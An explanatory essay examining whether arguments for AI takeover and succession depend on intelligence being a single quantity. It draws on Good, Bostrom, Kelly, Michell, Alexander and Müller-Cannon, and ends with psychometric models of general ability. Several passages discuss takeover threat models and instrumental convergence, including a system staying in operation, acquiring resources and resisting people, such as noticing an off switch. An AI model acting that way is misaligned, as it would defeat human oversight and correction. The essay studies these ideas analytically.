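# Superintelligence, AI takeover and AI succession: do the arguments need a single scale of intelligence?

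## What do the takeover and succession arguments claim, and where does "more intelligent" enter?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the future against the will of humans, suddenly or gradually. In AI succession, AI systems replace humans as the leading kind of agent, with or without a struggle. Most writers who take either prospect seriously begin from superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They usually argue that humans hold power over gorillas because humans are more intelligent, and that machines far more intelligent than humans would have roughly the same power over us. Critics answer that intelligence is not one quantity, so "far more intelligent" has no clear meaning. How much this objection weakens the arguments depends on which comparisons they rely on, and they rely on several.

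### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the argument its classic form. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a famous paragraph that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quotes at the start of his own study of the subject.

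Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so a machine that surpasses people at all of them could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, a better designer ought to be able to improve on it, and the improved machine could repeat the step. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He added a condition that popular quotations often omit, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

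The middle of this argument depends on only one human activity, machine design. The word "all" in the definition guarantees that the machine has that ability, but a machine that was superb at designing machines would start the same process even if it wrote sonnets badly. "All" matters again at the end, where Good concludes that human intelligence in general falls behind.

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already described the same explosion and allowed that it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 paper, excerpted on organism.earth's page *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, but none did.

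### Bostrom's definition and three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most of the later literature uses this definition. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it exceeds people in only one domain. Bostrom also distinguished three forms that a superintelligence might take.

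- **Speed superintelligence** does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's illustration is a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser intellects, organised so that the whole far outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of the same thing.
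- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom explains it by analogy: a chimpanzee with more time, or a larger troop of chimpanzees, would still not do what a human can.

Some of these forms are easier to measure than others. Speed is measured in time, so "ten thousand times faster" has an exact meaning, and one can at least count the members of a collective. Quality has no obvious unit, but people mostly have quality in mind when they imagine a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's.

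A system that is many times faster is also not necessarily many times more intelligent. Good supposed that computers might reach a pulse speed about a million times the brain's, but he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do an enormous number of things in parallel. Bostrom argues that the form of superintelligence matters less in the long run than at the start, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the technology to create the others. But this argument concerns what such systems could build, and it doesn't establish how much speed is equivalent to a given amount of quality.

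The term has recently acquired an official use that has little to do with Bostrom's. In September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. The long extracts from the accord in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* don't define the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) sets the American text on the dialogue, which also lacks a definition, beside a Chinese text that uses "AI" in the same places. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, under an executive order from the day of the accord, "super intelligence" for now means whatever "artificial intelligence" already means in federal statute. That definition covers ordinary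 software, so the official term doesn't imply a comparison with humans.

### How much is "greatly"?

Popular accounts sometimes put a number on the gap. In *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, an account of a talk by Bostrom, the economist Gans suggested that a superintelligence might have "a 6,000 IQ". An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. The average is 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points. A score of 6,000 would be about 393 standard deviations above the average. There are no people at that level to compare with, so the number means only "very clever", although it looks like a measurement.

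What we can infer from a number depends on the type of scale it belongs to. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the usual classification in 1946, and three of his types matter here.

An **ordinal scale** gives only an order. The Mohs scale of hardness, for example, ranks a mineral above those it can scratch. It puts topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but the differences in hardness are far from equal. Other ways of measuring hardness put corundum at roughly twice topaz and diamond at several times corundum. Replacing 8, 9 and 10 with 8, 50 and 51 would lose no information, because any numbers that keep the order work equally well.

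An **interval scale** has equal steps, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention (the freezing point of water). In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Comparisons between differences stay the same in either system, so a rise of 20 degrees Celsius is still twice a rise of 10 after both are converted to Fahrenheit. In general, replacing every value *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, preserves all the information in the scale.

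A **ratio scale**, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, and is still twice as long when both are measured in feet, because changing the unit only multiplies every value by the same positive number.

People talking about superintelligence ordinarily switch between these types without noticing. "This system is more intelligent than any human" needs only an order. "The gap between it and us is wider than the gap between us and chimpanzees" compares two gaps, so it needs equal steps, or at least a way to rank gaps. "It is a thousand times as intelligent as we are" and "its intelligence doubles every year" both need a true zero of intelligence. Establishing the first of these statements does not establish any of the others.

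### Profiles and dominance

The comparisons so far have measured one attribute, but Good compared the computers of his own day with people on several. He wrote that the machine had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and man the advantage in imagination. He was comparing capability profiles, which are each system's scores on many separate abilities, not summed into one number.

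We can rank some systems by their profiles without an overall scale. One system *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every ability compared and better on at least one. The scores below are invented, and each is out of 100 on its own test.

| Ability | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Programming | 75 | 70 | 85 |
| Persuasion | 60 | 60 | 40 |
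| Long-term planning | 70 | 50 | 30 |

A dominates B because it is equally good at persuasion and better at everything else. A and C can't be ranked this way, because C is better at proofs and programming and A is better at persuasion and planning. B and C can't be ranked either.

Adding up the columns would force a ranking, with C ahead of B by 245 points to 240. But equal weights are a choice, and if persuasion and planning count double, B leads C by 350 to 315. A beats B under any positive weights. Dominance therefore appeals to anyone who doubts that intelligence is one quantity. It needs only an order within each row, with no common unit for proofs and persuasion and no decision about which matters more. However, dominance often gives no answer, because a single exception breaks it, and a longer list of abilities brings more chances of an exception.

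Good's and Bostrom's definitions look less dependent on a single scale than the critics' answer suggests. Good's is an extreme dominance claim, in which the machine has to beat the cleverest person at each activity, whoever that person is. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" doesn't require strict dominance because it tolerates a few exceptions, but someone has to judge which exceptions are too important to ignore. Neither definition requires adding up scores across abilities. Both do require a margin ("far surpass", "greatly exceeds"), and a ranking isn't enough to establish a margin, even on a single ability.

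### The argument in four steps

Authors differ in the details, but the standard argument for takeover or succession runs as follows.

1. AI systems come to surpass humans in intelligence.
2. Their intelligence keeps growing until it is well beyond the human level.
3. This greater ability becomes power over humans.
4. AI systems then rule humans or replace them.

**AI passes humans.** This claim ranks AI against humans, and dominance would be enough to establish it. Many writers use a weaker standard, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI*, a background paper from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that the term is commonly defined as a system that matches or exceeds human-level capabilities "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". Applying this definition requires a list of tasks and a human benchmark for each, but not a total score. It does require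 a way to count tasks, and the count depends on how finely they are divided. Programming, for example, could be one task or four hundred. The definition also doesn't specify which humans set the benchmark, so people will disagree about whether a system has passed "humans" if it beats the median adult at nearly everything but trails the best specialist in most fields.

**It keeps growing well beyond them.** This step depends most on a scale, because it compares distance as well as order. "Well beyond" describes a gap, and an "explosion" describes a rate of growth. Good's loop is the classic reason for expecting both, and the philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt it so that it can run on a narrower capacity than intelligence as a whole. There is also reason to expect growth without any loop, because companies keep spending money on better systems. Either way, a defender has to say what is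 growing and in what units, or else restate the step as a series of orderings in which each generation dominates the one before. Such a series gives a direction but not, by itself, a distance, so a thousand successive improvements might add up to a great deal or to very little.

**Greater ability becomes power.** An AI system that sought control would face organised humanity, with its governments, armies and other AI systems, so outperforming any individual at every mental task may not be enough. Only the abilities relevant to control matter here, and there may be only a few. How far an advantage in them would give the system influence over events is an open question.

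Some authors define superintelligence by the danger it poses. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues against building superintelligence at all, and its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is superhuman enough for it to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition suits a treaty because it specifies the danger directly, without using an intelligence scale. As a premise, however, it makes a superintelligence able to destroy humanity by definition, so the dispute becomes whether continued progress would ever produce such a system.

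Bostrom named two further theses that explain why a powerful system might use its power against people. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so a system would not come to share human values merely by becoming very capable. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for nearly any final goal. A capable system would therefore have some reason to pursue these aims, whatever its final goal, and to resist people who stood in the way. The orthogonality thesis does not need a scale of intelligence, because "level" can be replaced with "profile" without losing anything. Almost any set of abilities can serve almost any goal.

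**AI rules or replaces humans.** As a prediction, this step adds no new comparison of intelligence. If AI systems have decisive power and use it, the outcome follows from that power, however they got it. Either takeover or succession could happen without the other. AI systems might seize control but keep humans as a managed population that still does much of the world's work, or humans might all willingly hand over their role, generation by generation.

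Succession also comes in two easily confused versions. One is a forecast that AI systems will replace humans as the leading kind of agent. The other is an endorsement, which holds that this would be good, or at least should not be resisted. A person can hold one without the other. Many who expect succession dread it, and someone could welcome it in principle but think it very unlikely. The endorsement often appeals to intelligence again, on the grounds that more intelligent beings have a better claim to the future. But even a perfect ratio scale of intelligence, with a true zero and agreed units, would only measure how much more intelligent the successors were. Anyone who thinks this entitles the successors to humanity's place still has to argue for the link between intelligence and worth.

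## What exactly is the objection that intelligence is not a quantity?

Critics who deny that intelligence is a quantity may be making any of four claims, and they often run them together.

1. Intelligence has many dimensions.
2. Nobody can therefore rank AI systems and humans by intelligence.
3. Even a valid ranking gives no amounts.
4. Measures designed for humans lose their meaning beyond the human range.

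The fact that intelligence has many dimensions does little on its own to weaken the standard argument, because Good's and Bostrom's definitions already cover many activities. If intelligence could not be ranked, the argument would fail at its first step, because "AI systems surpass humans" would be meaningless. If it could be ranked but did not come in amounts, the first step would hold, but the next step, that AI reaches a level well beyond ours, would be undermined. The failure of human measures would weaken that second step less, because someone might find a better measure. None of these four objections is about whether ability turns into power.

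### Many dimensions, and what follows from them

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made five claims against the usual expectations of superhuman AI. He argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argued that humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either, that cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials, that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

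Kelly thinks people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that will increase in machines until it passes the human level. He finds no scientific evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla in any order on such a scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic.

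These examples show that some pairs can't be ranked, but others may still be rankable. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, and takes an increase in intelligence to mean a gain on at least one of them with no loss on any other. This is dominance, and it gives "more intelligent" a clear meaning however many dimensions there are.

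Kelly himself relies on a comparison of this kind. He expects AI systems to exceed us on many dimensions but predicts that no single one will do everything better than we do, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. A system that did everything better than humans would make his prediction false, so the disagreement is about whether such a system will exist.

Kelly doubts it because he thinks engineers always face trade-offs, and a mind that does everything will lose to a specialist at each thing. He may well be right, but the takeover argument compares AI with people, and Kelly says people are not general-purpose either. A general system could lose to the best chess program and still beat every human at chess. Trade-offs also matter most between designs with the same resources. A system with far more computing power than its predecessor might improve on every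 dimension at once.

Kelly's other claims do not depend on how many dimensions intelligence has. He asks why the upper limit of intelligence should be far above us and not at our own level. This is a fair question, but we cannot infer where a limit is from the fact that it exists. In 2017 he could find no measure on which AI performance was doubling at regular intervals, only exponential growth in the resources going in. His last claim is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. He argues that experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells do, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. This is an objection to inferring power from ability, and it would apply even if intelligence had a perfect scale. Kelly accepts that he could be wrong about all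 of this, and he supports work on giving AI systems human values.

In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2021) objects that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "seem to assume" that intelligence is one-dimensional and that intelligent agents form a well-ordered set, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length. For a finite collection of minds, "well-ordered" means that they can all be ranked in a single line. Müller is right to object to any graph that puts every mind on one axis. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence only requires placing the AI system above humans, without ranking the octopus or the parrot.

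### An order is not an amount

The objection that intelligence does not come in amounts is harder to answer, and older than the debate about AI. The psychologist Joel Michell argued in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) that psychologists had never shown that the attributes they claim to measure come in amounts.

Michell holds that an attribute is quantitative only if it has a particular structure. Any two different amounts must differ by a third amount of the same attribute, as a length of two metres exceeds one of 1.5 metres by half a metre. Amounts must also add up to the same total in any order and any grouping. A continuous quantity also has no gaps, so another amount always lies between any two. The mathematician Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that amounts with this structure stand in definite ratios to one another, and Michell defines measurement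 as finding or estimating the ratio of an amount to a unit. An attribute can have this structure even if nobody can show it directly by laying amounts end to end. Temperature and density are quantities, although the evidence for their structure is entirely indirect.

Scientists must therefore test whether the attribute has this structure before it makes sense to build an instrument that measures it. One of Michell's tests, put in terms of loudness, uses two series of three tones, each rising in volume. Suppose a listener judges the first step in loudness to be the same in both series, and the second step too. If differences in loudness add up, the listener must also judge the total rise to be the same in both. Real listeners might not, so this has to be tested.

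Michell argues that psychology began making instruments to measure mental attributes without first testing whether those attributes were quantities. When Charles Spearman proposed a general ability behind people's scores on different mental tests (the origin of the g factor), he tested how many abilities were needed to explain the scores, but not whether those abilities were quantities. Later, S. S. Stevens, who classified the types of scale, defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule. On that definition, almost any scoring procedure is measurement. Michell found 44 books that defined measurement in one university's psychology library. The definitions in 39 of them followed Stevens's pattern, and none of the 44 resembled the definition used in physics.

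In 1997 Michell claimed only that the hypothesis of amounts was untested, not that it was false. He later went further, in an argument that the philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi examines in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* Michell's example is a scale of independence in old age, which lists tasks such as climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. Someone who can do everything another person can, and one thing more, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, so in Michell's view it makes no sense to ask which is larger. He says the same of mathematics tests, because the knowledge needed to get from easy questions to moderate ones differs in kind from the knowledge needed to get from moderate questions to hard ones.

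Larroulet Philippi replies that if independence is just this collection of abilities, people often can't even be ranked by it. Two people who lose their abilities in different sequences can't be compared, because each can do something the other can't. He adds that psychologists don't have to define the attribute as the collection. They can posit an underlying property that explains the performances and then try to measure it, as physicists did with temperature over several centuries. Researchers would also have to build and test quantitative theories of that property, and they have no such theories for most human attributes. So no one has yet shown that intelligence comes in amounts, or that it can't.

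Mike Brock's 2026 essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus makes Michell's charge against the AI industry. Brock doesn't define intelligence and thinks he doesn't need to, because he objects only that nobody has justified the assumption that it is a quantity. He criticizes, among others, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and that "linearly increasing intelligence" has super-exponential economic value. As Brock says, "linearly" means something only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence.

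Altman could answer the objection by treating his formula as a definition. One unit of intelligence would then be, say, one doubling of resources, and his claim would be that each doubling multiplies economic value by more than the last one did. Economists could test that claim, but it would be about money and computing and would no longer mention intelligence.

Brock sees a similar substitution in definitions of AGI based on economic value. Money is a quantity, but a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates.

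### Measures made for people

IQ scores only compare people with one another, so the size of the population limits the highest possible score. If IQ followed the bell curve exactly and all of the world's roughly eight billion people took the test, the top score would be about 195, far below Gans's 6,000. Tests also have a maximum score, so two systems that answer every question correctly get the same result, even if one could have answered far harder questions.

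The same objection applies to measuring AI progress in school grades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and extrapolated the trend to AGI by 2027. Brock objects that grades name a sequence of changes that children happen to go through. Nothing guarantees that a machine goes through the same sequence, or that the steps are the same size, and the scale ends at the last grade.

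This objection is narrower than the one about amounts, because some measures still work beyond the human range. Chess ratings apply to programs stronger than the best human player, since programs can play one another. The time taken to solve a problem can also be measured for systems faster than any human. But each of these measures covers only one activity, so it extends a single row of a capability profile and doesn't provide an overall score.

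### The comparison with strength

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest defence of ordinary talk about intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He responds to the complaint that arguments for an intelligence explosion require Platonism, meaning a belief in some pure essence of intelligence. Alexander thinks they require only that intelligence exist in the same fuzzy way as other concepts, which he describes as bundles of useful correlations.

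Alexander compares intelligence to strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means that Tyson would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights, gripping and countless other tasks. People use one word for all these abilities because someone who is better at one is nearly always better at the others. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more, and Alexander says that anyone who insisted on an objective winner would be taking the concept too far. He adds that "strength" would be a worthless idea if arm strength had no correlation with grip strength, and neither had any with winning fights.

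In the same way, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler because he is better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and much else, while the question of whether Einstein or Beethoven was more intelligent may have no answer. Alexander's evidence that these abilities go together is that verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72, almost as strongly as the grip strengths of a person's two hands, which correlate at 0.76. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, 0.72 means that if you pick two test-takers at random, the one with the higher mathematics score also has the higher verbal score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tendency is strong, but Alexander acknowledges that it has many exceptions. For example, Garry Kasparov, once the best chess player in the world, scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high but probably lower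 than some professors at the local university would score.

He then extends the idea beyond people. Humans beat chimpanzees and cows at both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both. He thinks this happens with AI systems because bigger networks, better arranged and with more training data, improve across a very wide range of tasks. He expects AI to surpass us in enough ways, though not all, that comparing the gap to the one between humans and chimpanzees will feel appropriate.

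This works as a reply to Kelly, because "smarter than" can be clear in some cases and have no answer in others, like most comparisons in ordinary language. It does not answer Michell, because we can conclude from the bundle that Tyson is stronger than the grandmother, but not by how much. One could at least give the difference in kilograms for each lift, whereas many mental abilities have no such unit. The comparison with chimpanzees is between two gaps, so it requires information about their sizes that the bundle doesn't provide.

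A correlation found in one population also need not hold in another. The SAT figure describes people who took the test, all of whom have human brains and most of whom had similar schooling. A pocket calculator doesn't fit the pattern, since it does perfect arithmetic but can't read. Alexander's argument also requires the abilities of AI systems to rise together, and human test scores can't show that they do.

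To show that an explosion is at least coherent, he imagines steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can become stronger still. He is right to claim only coherence for the example, because one box gives one dose. A continuing explosion would need more boxes, each just loose enough to open with the strength gained from the last. The economist Robin Hanson once parodied such arguments with an explosion of "betterness".

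### Ten abilities and a gap

Suppose we compare two systems from the same population on ten independent abilities, with no common factor. Each system is equally likely to lead on each ability, so the chance that a given one leads on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Dominance is very rare in this case, as Kelly's picture would suggest.

Now suppose one system comes from a population that averages 3 standard deviations higher on every ability, with the same spread. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the expected lead is 3 ÷ 1.41, or about 2.12 standard deviations of that difference. On a bell curve, this gives the system a 98.3% chance of leading on any one ability. Multiplying ten such chances together gives about an 84% chance of leading on all ten. The table gives the results for other gaps and for a hundred abilities.

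| Average lead on every ability, in standard deviations | Chance of leading on all 10 | Chance of leading on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 6% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 84% | 18% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98% |

A large enough gap therefore makes one system better than another at every ability, even if there is no general factor of intelligence and the abilities are as separate as Kelly says.

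Correlation between abilities makes dominance more likely, but it remains uncommon when there is no gap between the populations. If every pair of the ten abilities correlates at 0.5, the chance that a given system leads on all ten rises from 1 in 1,024 with no correlation to 1 in 11. In nine of every eleven pairs of systems, neither leads on all ten. Alexander's clear cases, such as Einstein and the toddler, are clear mainly because the gaps are enormous.

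But the example assumes a gap on every ability, which is the point in dispute. Suppose the stronger system has an advantage of 3 standard deviations on nine abilities and none on the tenth. Its chance of leading on all ten falls from 84% to 43%. If it is 3 standard deviations behind on the tenth, the chance is about 1.5%. A common cause that improves every ability, such as Alexander's bigger and better networks, would be one reason to expect a gap on all of them. Without such a reason, a critic can accept the arithmetic and still expect exceptions, perhaps more important ones than Bostrom's definition allows.

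### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Another objection would hold even if intelligence had a perfect scale. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the case for existential risk from AI, meaning here a risk of human extinction, uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In this premise, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, but more of it. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. There the word means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If the two senses differ, it does not follow from these premises that AI poses an existential risk.

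Müller and Cannon argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout does not help. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. A system with more general intelligence than ours should be able to do the same, so orthogonality looks doubtful. Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. A superhuman Go program has plenty of that but threatens nobody, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look further and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can realise this would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

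They consider two ways to repair the argument. A defender could hold that no goal is better than any other, so a system could not find a better one by reflecting, but they find nobody in the debate who states and justifies this assumption. Or the defender could say that a system might see that its goal was wrong and not be moved to change it. They think this is possible but needs an argument. They conclude that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, but allow that they may have made a mistake and that badly designed instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

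Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because noticing the off switch helps a system win at Go, as does all the other reasoning in the dangerous scenarios. He distinguishes considering a thought from concluding that it is true. The Go system can consider whether killing people is bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", it may correctly answer no. Similarly, a system that wants as many paperclips as possible can ask itself whether to care about ecosystems instead, but it will judge the question by its present goal, and switching would usually mean fewer paperclips. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the system changes its goal. He also leaves some questions open about moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's goals.

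His reply shows that the line Müller and Cannon call arbitrary need not be arbitrary. A system can pursue the questions whose answers serve its goal and have no reason to act on the rest. But the reply assumes that the system has a clear final goal from the start. Häggström doubts that humans have one, and suggests that we are flexible about our goals because we are confused about what we want. An AI system with the same confusion might well revise its goals. That would not make it safe, because reflection could lead it to almost any goal. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it, and they say that a superintelligent being might come to accept that view.

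## What does research on humans and animals show about general ability?

Scott Alexander's defence of the phrase "more intelligent" depends on mental abilities being correlated. In people they are, and few findings in psychology have held up as well. But psychologists still disagree about why, and the reason affects whether we should expect the same correlation in animals or machines.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

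Charles Spearman published the first evidence in 1904, in *General Intelligence*. He tested how finely children at a village school could distinguish pitches, brightnesses and weights, and compared the results with three people's ratings of the children's intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense and a rating were positive, and they averaged 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

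Measurement errors weaken correlations, so Spearman estimated how strong this one would be without them. He divided the observed correlation, 0.38, by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, where 0.55 is the average correlation among the ratings and 0.25 the average among the sensory tests, and got about 1. Spearman took this to mean that whatever the ratings had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, the correct value because both had aimed at the same bands.

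At a preparatory school where Spearman tested only 33 boys, the same formula gave a correlation of 1.04 between musical abilities and school subjects. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so these estimates were imprecise. Spearman also found that the pattern had a limit, because two Latin exercises correlated with two French ones at only 0.86 after correction, which meant each language also involved something specific to it.

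Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". His wording allows for one cause or several, and psychologists have argued about which is right ever since. The positive correlations themselves, which psychologists call the *positive manifold*, are no longer in doubt. A 1993 analysis by John Carroll found a general factor across more than 460 data sets, as Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) recount in *The evolution of general intelligence*.

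### Extracting a factor

Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and their scores correlate as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Reading | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Mental rotation | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

The simplest factor model treats each score as a mixture of one general factor, g, and a part specific to that test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

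We can therefore find vocabulary's loading by multiplying its correlations with reading and arithmetic, then dividing by the correlation between reading and arithmetic. The loadings of reading and arithmetic cancel, leaving the square of vocabulary's loading, which is (0.56 × 0.48) ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. Vocabulary's loading is the square root of this, 0.8. Using arithmetic and mental rotation instead gives the same answer, since (0.48 × 0.40) ÷ 0.30 is also 0.64. The other loadings are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These four loadings reproduce all six correlations, which is not possible for every table of correlations.

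Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance (the spread in people's scores) on that test that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average 43.5%. Burkart and colleagues report that g typically explains around 40% of the variance in real sets of tests.

Real tables also tend to contain clusters of closely related tests. If vocabulary and reading correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.56, the first calculation would give a squared loading of 0.80 for vocabulary, while the second would still give 0.64. One factor could no longer account for all the correlations, and we would need to add a verbal factor that the two tests share.

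The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, now widely accepted, organises such clusters into a hierarchy, with specific abilities at the bottom and broader ones above them. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (using acquired knowledge and skill). These also correlate with one another, so the model places g, the general factor, at the top. The model thus includes both many dimensions and a general factor, and evidence for one does not refute the other.

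### Why the scores correlate

The most direct explanation is that g is a real property of each person that improves performance on every test. Spearman suggested that it was a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of information processing, working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and brain size. The main criticism of this view, made in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, is that after a century of research, researchers still do not agree on what g is or how it works in the brain.

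The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how the correlations could arise without any general ability. In his **sampling theory**, each test draws on many small, independent mental processes, and two tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important processes, and vocabulary uses a random 640 of them and reading a random 490. On average, the two tests share about 314. The expected correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 640 × 490, which gives 0.56, the figure in the table above. If arithmetic uses 360 processes and mental rotation 250, the expected correlations match the whole table. In this model, a test's loading on g reflects only how many processes the test uses.

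Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who defended g, objected that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although a narrow test should use few processes. They also pointed out that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage can also impair one ability very specifically, which is surprising if each process serves many abilities.

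A different explanation came in 2006 from van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. In their **mutualism** model, abilities begin unrelated and help one another grow. Better short-term memory, for example, makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. The model adapts an equation that biologists use for interacting species:

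d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ, summing over every *j* other than *i*.

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of one mental process and *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows. *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach alone, which depends on resources such as the relevant parts of the brain. *M*ᵢⱼ sets how much process *j* helps it. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ reaches *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, the level it would reach alone plus the help from the other processes.

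Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew every person's *K* values independently, so nobody had a general resource, and set every *M* to 0.05. Solving the equation for this case shows that raising a person's *K* for one process by one unit raises that process by about 1.14 units and each of the other 15 by about 0.19. The expected correlation between any two processes is therefore about 0.51. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and a model with a single general factor fitted them well. With *M* at zero, the correlations disappeared.

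In this model, two people can have the same overall score, one because of strong memory resources and the other because of strong language resources. When the researchers made help stronger within four groups of processes than between them, the simulation also produced four broad factors with a general factor above them. But the researchers chose the value 0.05 arbitrarily, so the simulation shows only that mutual help could produce the human pattern.

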